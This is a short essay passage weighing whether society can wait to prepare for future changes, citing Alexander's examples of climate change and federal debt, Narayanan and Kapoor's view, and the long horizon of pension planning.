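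A delay also helps only if people use it. Alexander cites climate change and the $36 trillion American federal debt as problems that earlier generations left to grow. Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to plan for a world beyond the one they describe, because people will be better able to prepare once they get there. Waiting works for rules that a government can change quickly, but it works less well for pensions, since a 25-year-old who started paying into one in 2026 will probably retire in the late 2060s.
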